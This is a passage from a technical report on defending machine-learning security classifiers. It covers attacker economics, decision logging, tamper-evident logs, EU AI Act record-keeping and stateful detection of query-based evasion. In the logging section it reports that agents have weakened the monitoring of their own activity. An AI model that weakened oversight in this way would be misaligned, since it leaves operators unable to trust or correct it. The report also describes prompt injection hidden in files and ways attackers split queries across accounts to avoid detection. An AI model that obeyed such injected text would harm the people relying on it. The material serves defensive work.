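Training costs matter mainly to small operators. If every error costs the same amount c, and robust training adds D to the cost of each decision, robust training breaks even when c = D / (A·p − z). Suppose robust training costs an extra $100,000 per quarter, with A = 0.95, p = 0.01 and z = 0.005. The mail service makes 900 million decisions in 90 days, so it breaks even if each error costs about 2.5 cents. A company that makes 10,000 decisions in the same time breaks even only if each error costs about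 $2,200.

All these calculations require a value for p, and most operators have no records from which to estimate one. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, whatever the operator thinks of the danger, because this gives a probable upper limit on p. By the usual rule of thumb, if n random checks find no attacks, p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean checks, an operator can say that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 inputs are attacks. Lowering that limit to the mail service's true rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean checks, or 5,000 hours at a minute each. Logs that reveal suspicious accounts would let staff check inputs that are more likely to be attacks, but the sample would no longer be random.

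The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. An operator can doubt that robust training is worth the money and still suspect that attacks are going undetected. Raff and colleagues' argument against buying one expensive defence before knowing p is no reason to avoid finding out what p is.

### One threat model, before and after the evidence

Raff and colleagues' formula includes only the defender's costs, but a threat model also has to include the attacker's. An attacker posting spam on Facebook, for example, has to pass checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before the system examines the post's content.

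The recorded attacks suggest a different threat model from the one a researcher might begin with, which covers only the last check, on content. None of these attacks comes from Facebook, but spammers elsewhere have faced similar obstacles.

| Part of the threat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get one spam post past the content model | Get enough posts in front of users to make a profit |
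| Knowledge | The model's score for every post | Which posts stay up, pooled with other spammers' results |
| Budget | 1,000 free queries | Accounts, which cost money and which failed attempts use up |
| System | The content model alone | All four checks, and any user feedback that trains them |

The entry on pooled knowledge comes from the survey respondent whose users tested comments and shared what they learned. If 50 people each try 20 posts, together they make 1,000 queries without any single account looking especially busy. The entry on feedback comes from the hijacked mailboxes that voted "not spam", because such votes may let a spammer retrain a filter they can't get past.

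Putting numbers on the second threat model changes which defences look worthwhile. Suppose that half of a spammer's attempts pass the check for automation, 40% of those pass the account check, half of those pass the activity check, and 20% of the rest pass the content check. The share that reaches users is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

Each attempt uses up a $1 account, and each post that gets through earns $20. The average attempt earns 40 cents, less than the account costs, so the spammer gives up.

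Now suppose an attack beats the content model every time. Its success rate in a paper would be 100%, but 10% of attempts now succeed against the whole system. The average attempt earns $2, of which $1 is profit, so the attack is a serious threat if the spammer can afford to develop it. At a development cost of $5,000, it pays for itself after 5,000 attempts.

The operator could make the content model robust, but better checks on new accounts could also remove the attacker's average profit. If those checks cut the share of accounts that pass from 40% to 20%, only 5% of attempts succeed. An average attempt then earns exactly what it costs, even though the content model still fails every time. Raising the price of an account to $2 would also make the average attempt break even.

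The earlier checks also make the attack harder to develop. They stop 90% of attempts before they reach the content model, so a method that needs 1,000 queries to that model would take about 10,000 posts and $10,000 worth of accounts. The spammer also can't tell which check blocked a post. Even an attack that always gets past the content model would have about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and the spammer might well abandon it.

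These figures are based on the assumption that the checks are independent, which favours the defender, because a stolen account with years of normal history may pass the account and activity checks together. The white-box attacker should also stay in the threat model, even though no such attack is on record. If someone steals the content model or an employee leaks it, the spammer can develop an attack on a private copy without risking any accounts. Raff and colleagues reasonably treat robustness as a second line of defence for such cases, after ordinary protection against theft.

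When the reward is large, the calculation can give the opposite answer. The fake invoices in Shanghai were worth about $77 million, which would have paid for many modified phones. Limiting the number of attempts does little to deter an attacker who needs only a few successes. For the Shanghai case, Raff and colleagues suggested replacing face recognition with fingerprints or a cryptographic key given to people in person.

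### Whether AI agents make attacks cheaper

Labour is a large part of an attacker's costs, and AI agents can now do some of it. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected that AI would mainly improve attackers' existing methods, and would make effective attacks easier for unskilled criminals.

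The assessment is a forecast about cyberattacks in general, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on classifiers, but cheaper labour could encourage those too. The third-placed contestant in the 2021 phishing contest worked alone and finished within 12 days. At $400 a day, 12 full days of such work would cost $4,800, too much for a phishing campaign that brings in $1,000. If an agent could do the same work for $100, the campaign would be worth doing. The number of attacks could then rise sharply without any new methods.

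Cheaper labour doesn't necessarily push criminals towards attacking models, because it also makes their other methods cheaper. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attackers still overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks optimised against a model. But they support this with studies from 2023 and 2024, so the preference may have changed.

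Where attackers get quick feedback, evasion may become cheaper faster than other crimes. An agent that can submit a file to a scanner and see at once whether it passed can keep trying variants without supervision. An agent helps much less when each attempt uses up something the attacker has to buy. In the Facebook example, an agent might cut the $5,000 development cost to almost nothing, but the spammer would still have to pay $1 for every account.

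Persistence can also work against the attacker. An agent that tries 10,000 variants where a person would have tried 300 leaves more evidence, which makes the attack more likely to be noticed if the operator keeps records. Raff and colleagues expected that attacks on models would eventually become the easiest route into companies that improved only their ordinary security. Agents could make that happen sooner, and a company that has fixed its passwords and software may reach that point before other companies do.

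## What to log for each decision

An attacker who tries hundreds of variants leaves useful evidence only if the operator logs each decision separately, in enough detail to compare the attempts. The table shows an example record, with invented values, for one attachment in the hypothetical mail service.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | 48213907 | Which entries on other servers concern this attachment? |
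| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | What happened just before and after? |
| Account | Sender 70418 | What else did this sender try? |
| Input fingerprint | Exact hash and similarity hash | Has this file, or one like it, appeared before? |
| Stored input or features | Copy held until 30 August 2026 | What exactly did the model receive? |
| Model version | 41 | Did the same model make similar errors? |
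| Preprocessing version | Parser 12.3 | Did a change in file handling cause the error? |
| Score | 0.62 | How suspicious did the file look to the model? |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Would a different setting have stopped it? |
| Action | Delivered | Could the file have done harm? |
| Other detectors | Signature scanner: clean. Macro analyser: suspicious | Which component was wrong? |
| Human override | None | Did a member of staff change the result? |
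| Later outcome | Malware, confirmed 9 June 2026 | Was the decision correct? |

In this example, a newer model flagged the stored copy three months after delivery, and an analyst confirmed it was malware. The investigator can see that model 41 missed the file while the macro analyser rated it somewhat suspicious, and can look up everything else that sender 70418 sent.

The fingerprint needs both a cryptographic hash and a similarity hash. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one, so the hash can't be used to link variants of a file. A similarity hash gives similar codes to similar files, which lets an investigator group the variants.

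The stored input should be what the classifier actually received. For a web page, the address isn't enough, because the site may use cloaking.

Logging version numbers helps to distinguish attacks from bad updates. If misses rise on the day a new parser goes live, the parser is the likely cause. An operator whose defence depends on a secret key, as Gmail's now does, would also want to log the number of the key in use, but not the key itself.

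A log of scores reveals more than a log of actions. Suppose one account submits files that score 0.93, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.79. The actions would show only that three files were blocked and one was delivered, but the scores show somebody edging a file under the threshold. The log also needs a separate score for each check. In the face-recognition frauds, an investigator would have needed the match score and the result of either the test for a live camera image or the driving licence check.

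Operators should log a decision's later outcome as a new entry linked to the original, with the outcome's date and source, because labels can change more than once. Overwriting the original entry would also hide what the operator knew at the time.

Files that never receive a score need records too. If only the model writes to the log, an attachment that crashes the parser or exceeds the time limit may leave no record.

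Operators can take some field names from existing standards. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework provides common names for security events, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for calls to language models. Operators will probably still have to add fields such as the threshold and the preprocessing version.

### Why delivered files need records

A log of only blocked inputs misses every successful evasion, because those are inputs that the classifier allowed. Such a log would have contained none of the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first.

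Suppose the attacker in the mail service sends 100 variants, and the scanner blocks 70 and delivers 30. A log of only the blocked files shows 70 successes for the defence. A log of every decision might show that the scanner blocked nearly all of the first 60 variants but delivered all of the last 20, which means the attacker has found a method that works.

An operator needs records of the classifier's confident decisions to allow an input, or at least of a random sample of them. A log of only the doubtful cases, like the phishing detector's queue of uncertain pages, leaves out attacks that make the classifier confidently wrong.

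For the short records, a sample is a poor substitute for the whole. If the operator logs a random 1% of deliveries, the chance of catching at least one of the 30 delivered variants is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Even then, the log would probably contain only one variant, which would look like any other delivered file. Sampling makes more sense for the inputs, which take up much more space.

### Changes to training data and feedback

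A decision log can show that model 41 began to block a company's invoices, but not why. If the cause was poisoning, the attack happened before the decision, in the model's training data. When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would affect them most, 10 chose poisoning, the most common answer, and two chose adversarial examples.

To trace poisoning, the operator also needs records of user feedback and training runs. For each piece of feedback, such as a "not spam" vote, it needs the time, the account, the message and the vote. For each training run, it needs the dataset version, the code and settings, the previous model, the test results and the person who approved the release. An investigator can then trace a wrong decision back to the model that made it, the data used to train that model, and the accounts that supplied the data.

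For example, the investigator might compare the data behind models 40 and 41 and find 60,000 new spam votes, 4,000 of them from accounts created in the same week. The operator could remove those votes, retrain the model and check whether the invoices get through. Without the records, the operator would have to guess which votes to remove, or go back to an older model and lose what the newer one had learned about real spam.

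Software for managing machine learning can already supply much of this. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes version control and experiment tracking that document changes to data, features, settings and code, and let a team return to an earlier version if performance falls. Engineers use these tools mainly to reproduce results. The paper also cites earlier work that recommends tracking where data came from and logging all access to it. An investigator needs those records too, because version control might show that 60,000 votes arrived on Tuesday but not who cast them.

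These records may have to be kept longer than the decision log. A vote from two years ago can still affect today's model if it remains in the training data, so it makes sense to delete its record only after the last model trained on it is retired.

### Records for language-model analysts

When a language model reads suspicious files, a log of only the score and action omits most of what an investigator needs. The model receives trusted and untrusted text together, so the log should keep all of that text and mark where each part came from. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a sentence such as "the security team has cleared this file" came from the security team or the file.

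Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. The list includes all messages between the agent and its user, the model's reasoning tokens, the sources and versions of outside data, and everything the agent read or changed. It also includes the exact tool calls, their arguments and the responses, the identity under which the agent acted, and the person or agent that delegated the task. The scheme is preliminary. A model that only labels files needs fewer of these fields, but many become relevant once the model can release an email from quarantine.

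The list includes the authentication tokens an agent used, but anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them. Logging a hash of each token instead would still let an investigator match the token to the actions taken with it.

The log also needs to include the model's output, because running the same text through the model again may give a different answer. Refusals and errors need their own codes, because attackers have tried to stop AI tools from finishing their analysis, as with GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight. If the software records every unfinished analysis as "no verdict" and passes the file, the log will not show that such an attack succeeded.

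Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a log of low-level events may not show what the events mean. "Clicked at this position on the page" is accurate but nearly useless to an investigator, who needs to know that the agent clicked the "approve" button. For a mail analyst, the record should therefore include both "released attachment 48213907" and the network request that released it.

These logs contain the attacker's text, including any prompt injection. If another language model later summarises the logs, the injection could manipulate that model. Pustozerova and colleagues note that attackers may exploit agents that file or analyse incident reports, so a model that reads logs should not be able to change or delete them.

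### Testing the log with known attacks

Kumar and colleagues propose a practical way to check whether a list of fields is missing something. Developers identify the "high impact activities" in their system. They then run the attacks that would harm the organisation and check that they can trace the events in the telemetry (the data a system automatically reports about itself) back to each attack. They also make sure the events can go to the SIEM, so that analysts can follow the trail when they later investigate.

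In the mail service, a tester could send 100 variants of a harmless test file that the scanner treats as malicious. The log should contain 100 records from one account, with similar fingerprints, including records of the variants that were delivered. If it has only 94, the missing six may have crashed the parser. To test for poisoning, the tester could have 50 test accounts vote "not spam" on junk, then check that each vote can be traced to an account and a dataset version. This test should run on a copy of the system because the votes would poison the real filter. To test a language model used as an analyst, the tester could hide an instruction in white type and check that the log shows the text, its source and the model's response.

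An analyst who doesn't know the details of the test should then try to reconstruct the attack using only the SIEM. This is harder for the analyst than for the developers, who know where to look and may have other records. It also shows whether people who didn't build the model can understand the fields.

Kumar and colleagues recommend this test but report no trial of it, so the effort it takes and its success rate are unknown. It also covers only attacks that the testers have thought of. Even so, it is better to find a gap in the logs through a test than during a real investigation. The test is worth repeating after each major update, because a new parser or model can stop filling in a field without warning.

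### Storage and sampling

A record with all the fields in the sample might take 2 kilobytes. At 10 million decisions a day, that comes to

10,000,000 × 2 KB = 20 GB a day, or 3.6 TB in 180 days.

Keeping the inputs costs far more. At an average of 100 kilobytes each, they take 1 terabyte a day and 180 terabytes in 180 days. (At the 500 kilobytes assumed earlier for attachments, the total would be 900 terabytes.)

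Storing a program's features instead of the original file is a compromise. The EMBER2024 detector uses 2,568 numbers per program, which take about 10 kilobytes at four bytes each. The operator could run a retrained model on these numbers if it uses the same features. But if an attacker made the parser misread the file, the stored numbers contain that error, and the operator can find it only by examining the original file.

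The operator can also keep every record but only some inputs. Suppose blocked files, files with scores near the threshold, and files on which the detectors disagreed make up 2% of traffic. The operator keeps all of these files and a random 1% of the rest.

| Material kept for 180 days | Volume per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 20 GB | 3.6 TB |
| Features of all inputs | 103 GB | 18.5 TB |
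| About 3% of inputs | 30 GB | 5.4 TB |
| All inputs | 1 TB | 180 TB |

The first and third rows total 9 terabytes, a twentieth of the space needed to store all the inputs. The random 1% is important because it is the only part of the collection that includes files that every detector confidently misclassified. This sample should also be unpredictable. If the operator chose files by their ordinary hash, an attacker who learned the rule could compute the hash in advance and send only variants that fall outside the sample.

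Keeping every input for seven days also helps. It takes 7 terabytes of storage and gives staff a week to save an account's files if the account looks suspicious. It doesn't help with attacks discovered months later, such as those in the dataset that Joyce and colleagues built.

The SIEM may cost more than the disks, since many suppliers charge by the volume of data they take in. At an assumed $3 per gigabyte, 20 gigabytes a day would cost $10,800 over 180 days. An operator could instead send the SIEM only the fields that alert rules use and keep the full records in cheaper, searchable storage.

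Someone has to be able to find the logs, however long they are kept. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Limiting who can read the log

If the log stores features with scores, it gains 10 million pairs of inputs and outputs a day. An attacker who stole it could extract the model by training an imitation of the scanner on those pairs, without sending any queries. The threshold field would also show exactly how low a score has to be to get past the scanner.

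The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the records separate from the inputs, since most analysts need only the records. Opening a stored attachment could require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and each opening could be recorded in another log.

Hashing can also hide identities. An ordinary hash of an email address offers little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. A keyed hash requires a secret key, so an analyst without the key can see that one account sent 100 files but not whose account it is. A colleague who holds the key can identify the owner if the case becomes serious. The hashed data is still personal data when the operator holds it, because the operator can still link it to people.

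Keeping only a file's hash is less useful than keeping the file. If a mail service deletes an attachment but keeps its hash, it can later check whether a file now known to be malicious passed through. But it can't run a new model on the hash, and it can't recognise a variant of the file unless it also kept a similarity hash.

European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and Pustozerova and colleagues list the conflict between this rule and extensive logging as an unsolved research problem. They also distinguish between the evidence an organisation keeps and what it discloses in a report. An operator can hold detailed records briefly under tight control and share only a summary, but it still has to justify keeping the records. A mail service would find it easier to justify keeping one suspicious attachment for six months than keeping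 everybody's payslips for that long.

### Keeping the log where the system can't change it

An attacker who takes control of a scanner will want to remove the traces. A language-model agent could also tamper with its own log if it has permission to edit files on the machine that stores it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs to hide malicious activity if someone has programmed or compromised them to do so. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their activity.

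The simplest protection is to have other software write the log. In the mail service, the program that passes attachments to the model can record the input and the answer and send them to a separate server that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. Neither the model nor the scanner's administrators should have the password to that server.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. Each entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code:

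hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a cryptographic hash function. Changing entry 500 changes its code, which then no longer matches the one used in entry 501. An intruder with full control of the server could recalculate every later code, so the operator should copy the latest one to a different system, perhaps every hour. The intruder then couldn't alter anything older than an hour without leaving a mismatch.

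A chain can't reveal an event that never reached the log, but the operator can detect the gap by comparing two independent counts. If the mail servers handled 10,000,000 attachments and the log has 9,999,900 records, the operator should look for the missing 100.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, 2024). The logs must help identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use.

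Two other articles cover how long logs must be kept. Article 19, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers (the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name) to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Article 26(6), as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for deployers (the organisations that use the system).

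Six months matches the 180 days in the storage calculation, but it may be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the period could expire before anyone recognises a gradual attack. They also note that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date is also exempt from the new duties until its design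 changes significantly.

Most security classifiers will probably remain outside the rules even then. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has several relevant exceptions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list is exhaustive and explain how it applies to cybersecurity.

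| Classifier | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter or malware scanner in an ordinary company | No | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Intrusion detector at a water company | No, if used solely for cybersecurity | Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure |
| Bank's detector of financial fraud | No | Annex III lists credit scoring but excepts fraud detection |
| Selfie check against an identity document | No, if it only confirms a claimed identity | Annex III excepts one-to-one verification |
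| Fraud check within a system that prices life insurance | Yes | The insurance entry has no exception for fraud |
| Model that helps an authority revoke benefits over suspected fraud | Probably | The benefits entry has no exception for fraud |
| Security model built into a medical device | Possibly | It may count as a safety component under Annex I |

The European Commission gives a system that detects suspicious email addresses as an example of a cybersecurity system that falls outside the critical-infrastructure entry. This reading could change, because the guidelines are still a draft and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

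In insurance, whether fraud detection counts as high-risk depends on how the supplier builds and describes the product. According to the law firm William Fry, it falls outside the high-risk category only if it is properly a separate system with its own purpose. An insurer can't exempt its pricing model from the rules by adding a fraud detector to it.

The medical device is the least certain case. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that the draft guidance treats cybersecurity systems as potentially in scope under Annex I. The July 2026 amendments then revised the definition of a safety component, which now covers parts intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. A model that blocks malicious commands to an insulin pump could meet that definition, but it would count as high-risk only if it were also in a product that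 requires an independent assessment because of risks to health or safety.

According to the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A classifier that guards a defence ministry's secret network would therefore have no logging duty under it.

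## Turning logs into useful alerts

The hypothetical mail service logs 10 million entries a day, far more than anyone can read, so the operator needs rules that pick out possible attacks. The log contains several possible signs of an attack, but all of them also have innocent causes.

### Signs of an attack

A shift in overall scores can reveal a change that affects many inputs. If the share of attachments scoring above 0.5 doubles overnight, the cause may be a new parser, a poisoned training run or a large spam campaign. One attacker sending 100 files won't noticeably change that share, so it helps to also compare each account with its own history. If a firm's attachments have scored around 0.05 for a year and suddenly score 0.60, someone may have hijacked the account. A new account has no history to compare against, though, and attackers can usually open one.

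An attacker who changes a file in small steps to get it past the scanner may leave many scores close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and 0.2% of harmless attachments score between 0.70 and 0.80. That is 20,000 a day, so one such score doesn't justify an alert. But an account that sends 100 harmless attachments would average only 0.2 scores in that range, so ten would be very unusual. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe a similar method for image classifiers, which counts how often an account's inputs get almost equal probabilities for the model's top two answers. They object that the attacker may be close to success by the time these near-ties appear. Counting scores near the threshold also fails if a single change takes a file's score from very high to very low.

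When the model passes a file that the macro analyser flags as suspicious, one of them is wrong, and an analyst can find out which. Disagreement between detectors is a good sign of a file shaped to fool only one of them. Comparing detectors can't reveal an error they all make, as with the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal passed at first. Detectors also disagree for ordinary reasons. Two detectors that differ on 0.5% of attachments would produce 50,000 cases a day, so disagreement works better for ranking files that another rule has flagged than as an alert on its own.

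Near-duplicate inputs are the most direct sign that someone is testing variants, but they are common in legitimate mail, because payslips, invoices and monthly reports are made from the same templates. Checking for them also misses an attacker who tries 100 unrelated malicious files.

Sudden changes in feedback can reveal poisoning before the next training run. The operator can count the "not spam" votes for each sender and check whether they come from an unusual group of accounts, such as many opened in the same week. A retailer that asks customers to move its newsletter out of the junk folder causes a similar burst, but those customers' accounts will vary in age and habits. A patient attacker who adds a few votes a day may never cause a burst. Finding those votes requires months of records and a method such as the clustering that Ramachandran and colleagues used.

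Planted test inputs have known correct labels, which real traffic rarely has. The operator might send the scanner the same 1,000 known malicious files every hour, marked so that they never reach a recipient or the training data. The results should stay the same unless the model, parser or threshold changes, so even one new miss is worth investigating. These tests quickly reveal a broken scanner, a mistyped threshold or an update that no longer detects an old malware family. Because they can't detect missed tricks outside the test set, the operator should add every missed attack it discovers.

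A language model that reads suspicious files may also fail to give a verdict because it refuses, times out, reaches its input limit or produces an answer that the software can't interpret. All of these failures should escalate the file, and none should count as a clean verdict, because attackers such as UAC-0099 have apparently tried to cause them. Software can hold the file and retry after a timeout. A refusal should go to a person, since few ordinary attachments contain a request that a model would refuse. If the model reads 100,000 files a day and refuses one in 10,000, a person has ten files a day to check. Escalating failures doesn't help when an injected instruction makes the model answer "clean", because that answer looks like any other clean verdict.

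### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector combines these signals and flags individual attachments as likely attacks. It catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless attachments. With 100 attacks a day among 10 million attachments, it produces

100 × 0.9 = 90 true alerts, and

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts.

Fewer than 1% of the detector's alerts are real attacks. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless attachments, but about 100,000 harmless attachments arrive for every attack. Checking the roughly 10,000 false alerts each day, at five minutes per alert, would take 833 hours, or more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

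In general, if p is the base rate, t the share of attacks that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

A better catch rate hardly changes the result. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only about 1% of alerts would be real. The false-positive rate matters much more. For an alert to have even odds of being real, the detector could raise only 90 false alerts a day, which requires

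f = 90 / 9,999,900 ≈ 0.000009, or 9 in a million.

That is about 110 times lower than 0.1%. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a file would lower f, but it would probably lower t as well.

### Counting flags by account

Waiting for several flags from the same account removes most false alerts without a better detector. In the mail service, an honest account sends 100 attachments a day and gets 0.1 false flags on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets exactly five is

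C(100, 5) × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 0.00000007

C(100, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attachments from 100. Six or more flags are so unlikely that they hardly change the result. Across 99,999 honest accounts, a rule that requires five flags therefore raises about 0.007 false alerts a day, or about one every five months.

The attacker's account gets about 90 flags a day, so the rule is practically certain to catch it, on average after five or six attachments. Even if the detector caught only one attack in ten, the account would reach five flags on about 98% of days.

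But honest errors are often not independent. Suppose that 1,000 of the accounts belong to firms that each send 100 near-identical payslips, so the detector flags either all of a firm's attachments or none. Each firm has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alert each day, so the service gets one a day on average, about 140 times as many as before. If every account sent mail like this, there would be 100 false alerts a day and one true one, so again only about 1% of alerts would be real.

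An attacker can also spread the variants across many accounts. The table shows how the number of flags required affects both problems, assuming that errors are independent and that the attacker sends nothing else from the accounts.

| Flags required | False alerts per day | Accounts needed to send 100 variants without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | Not possible |
| 2 | 460 | 100 |
| 3 | 15 | 50 |
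| 4 | 0.4 | 34 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 25 |

At $1 an account, avoiding the five-flag rule would cost the attacker $25. Requiring three flags looks like a better choice, since a team can check 15 false alerts a day and the attacker needs twice as many accounts. The operator can also count flags across accounts that share a payment card, device or network address, since an attacker with 50 accounts may not have a separate one for each.

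### Stateful detection

Another way to group inputs is by similarity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) for image classifiers that customers query over the internet. Many black-box attacks make thousands of small changes to one image and record how the classifier's output changes, so an attacker's queries resemble each other far more than an ordinary customer's do.

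Their system keeps a store of each customer's recent queries. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because a slight rotation changes most of the pixels. An encoder, which is a neural network trained to give similar outputs for similar-looking images, therefore turns each query into 256 numbers. When a new query x arrives, the system finds the k stored queries nearest to it and calculates the mean distance:

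d(x) = (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(xₖ)‖) / k

E is the encoder, and x₁ to xₖ are the k nearest stored queries. If d(x) is below a fixed limit, the system flags the query as part of an attack. It can then cancel the account and delete the stored queries.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, give a small example with k = 3. The first three queries only fill the store, and the system compares the fourth with all of them. If the distances were 2, 3 and 4 and the limit were 5, the system would flag the query because the mean distance, 3, is below the limit. If the mean were not below the limit, the fourth query would join the store, and the system would compare the fifth with its three nearest neighbours among the four.

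Chen and colleagues chose k = 50. A larger k lets the operator set a higher limit for the same false-positive rate, but they found that the benefit levelled off at about 50. A larger k also delays detection, because the system can't flag anything until it has stored k queries. They set the limit so that 0.1% of the training images would cause a flag if someone sent them all in random order.

The researchers then attacked a classifier of small colour photographs. One attack took an average of about 325,200 queries to succeed and caused 6,377 detections. Another took 14,720 queries and caused 288 detections. Each detection uses up 51 queries, so these counts are about the highest possible. Attackers can adapt to such a defence, and the most effective adapted attack in the study caused 97 detections on average.

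An attacker loses an account with each detection. At $1 each, 97 accounts are expensive for a spammer who earns a few cents per message, but trivial for someone planning a fraud worth millions.

The defence needs little storage. A customer of Google's image service at the time could send at most 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. Chen and colleagues calculated that storing them all in encoded form would take 5.5 gigabytes.

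#### Searching across all accounts

Banning accounts does not stop an attacker who has plenty of them. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needed 328 queries. The attacker opened a new account after each ban, so the 2019 method stopped only six of them.

The Blacklight system compares each query with earlier queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values to remove tiny changes, then cuts the image into thousands of short overlapping strips and calculates a hash of each. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint, Blacklight flags and rejects the query.

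Looking up hashes is much faster than measuring distances. With a million small images stored, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per query. The 2019 method took 12 seconds when Li and colleagues put all the queries into a single store, which would be far too slow for a service that handles more than 100 inputs a second.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to nine queries and always within 42. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. A text version detected three attacks on a film-review classifier, each by the second query. This test is closer to spam filtering than the image tests are, but the researchers did not test malware or email attachments.

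Harmless inputs that resemble each other are a bigger problem. The table applies Blacklight's false-positive rates to the mail service's 10 million inputs a day.

| Harmless inputs in the test | Share flagged | Same share of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| A million varied photographs | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| Film reviews | 0.49% | 49,000 |
| Frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% | 174,000 |

Li and colleagues call these rates low, which may be true for their purpose. Blacklight rejects a query without banning the customer, so a false positive only denies a customer an answer about one photograph. A mail service, however, would have to delay 37,000 harmless attachments or ask staff to check them. More errors are acceptable in automatic responses than in alerts, but only when an error does little harm.

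The choice of similarity hash also affects the number of false alarms. An ordinary image hash, designed to recognise a picture even after heavy editing, wrongly flagged more than 10% of a collection of Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames. Malware scanners need a different kind of hash, but an operator should run the same test on a week of its own legitimate mail before connecting the hash to an alert.

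Li and colleagues removed exact copies before measuring these rates for Flickr photographs and video frames. Email contains many exact copies, such as a brochure sent to 5,000 people. The operator can usually ignore them too, since an attacker learns little from sending an unchanged file again.

#### Fewer false positives, fewer detections

An operator can reduce false positives by requiring a closer match before flagging a query. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that this has a price. In their simplest model, the defence sorts inputs into bins and flags any input that lands in the same bin as an earlier one. Let f be the false-positive rate and q the chance that an attacker's change moves an input from the centre of its bin into another bin. Then

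highest possible detection rate = 1 − q(1 − f)

Lowering f also lowers this ceiling. (For inputs with several features, the formula printed in the paper uses the chance that all the features change bin. One is enough to avoid a match, so the true ceiling is lower.)

The formula gives the direction of the trade-off, but the effect is tiny at realistic rates. With q = 0.3, cutting false positives from 0.1% to zero lowers the ceiling from 70.03% to 70%. The experiments are better evidence of a practical problem. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and a similar defence on samples of up to a million images, and detection on 100. Every limit they tried that caught more attacks also flagged more harmless images.

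The June 2026 study by Lee and colleagues tries to avoid this trade-off by adding a second test. Stills from a security camera look alike, but the model's scores for them should vary without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The system groups similar queries and, once a group has at least 15, applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones. It reports an attack only if the scores show such a pattern.

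The test data combined 50 queries from an attack with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table shows averages over five attacks, first for small images and then for larger ones.

| Method | Attack queries caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% and 91% | 31% and 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% and 54% | 0% and 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% and 100% | 0% and 6% |

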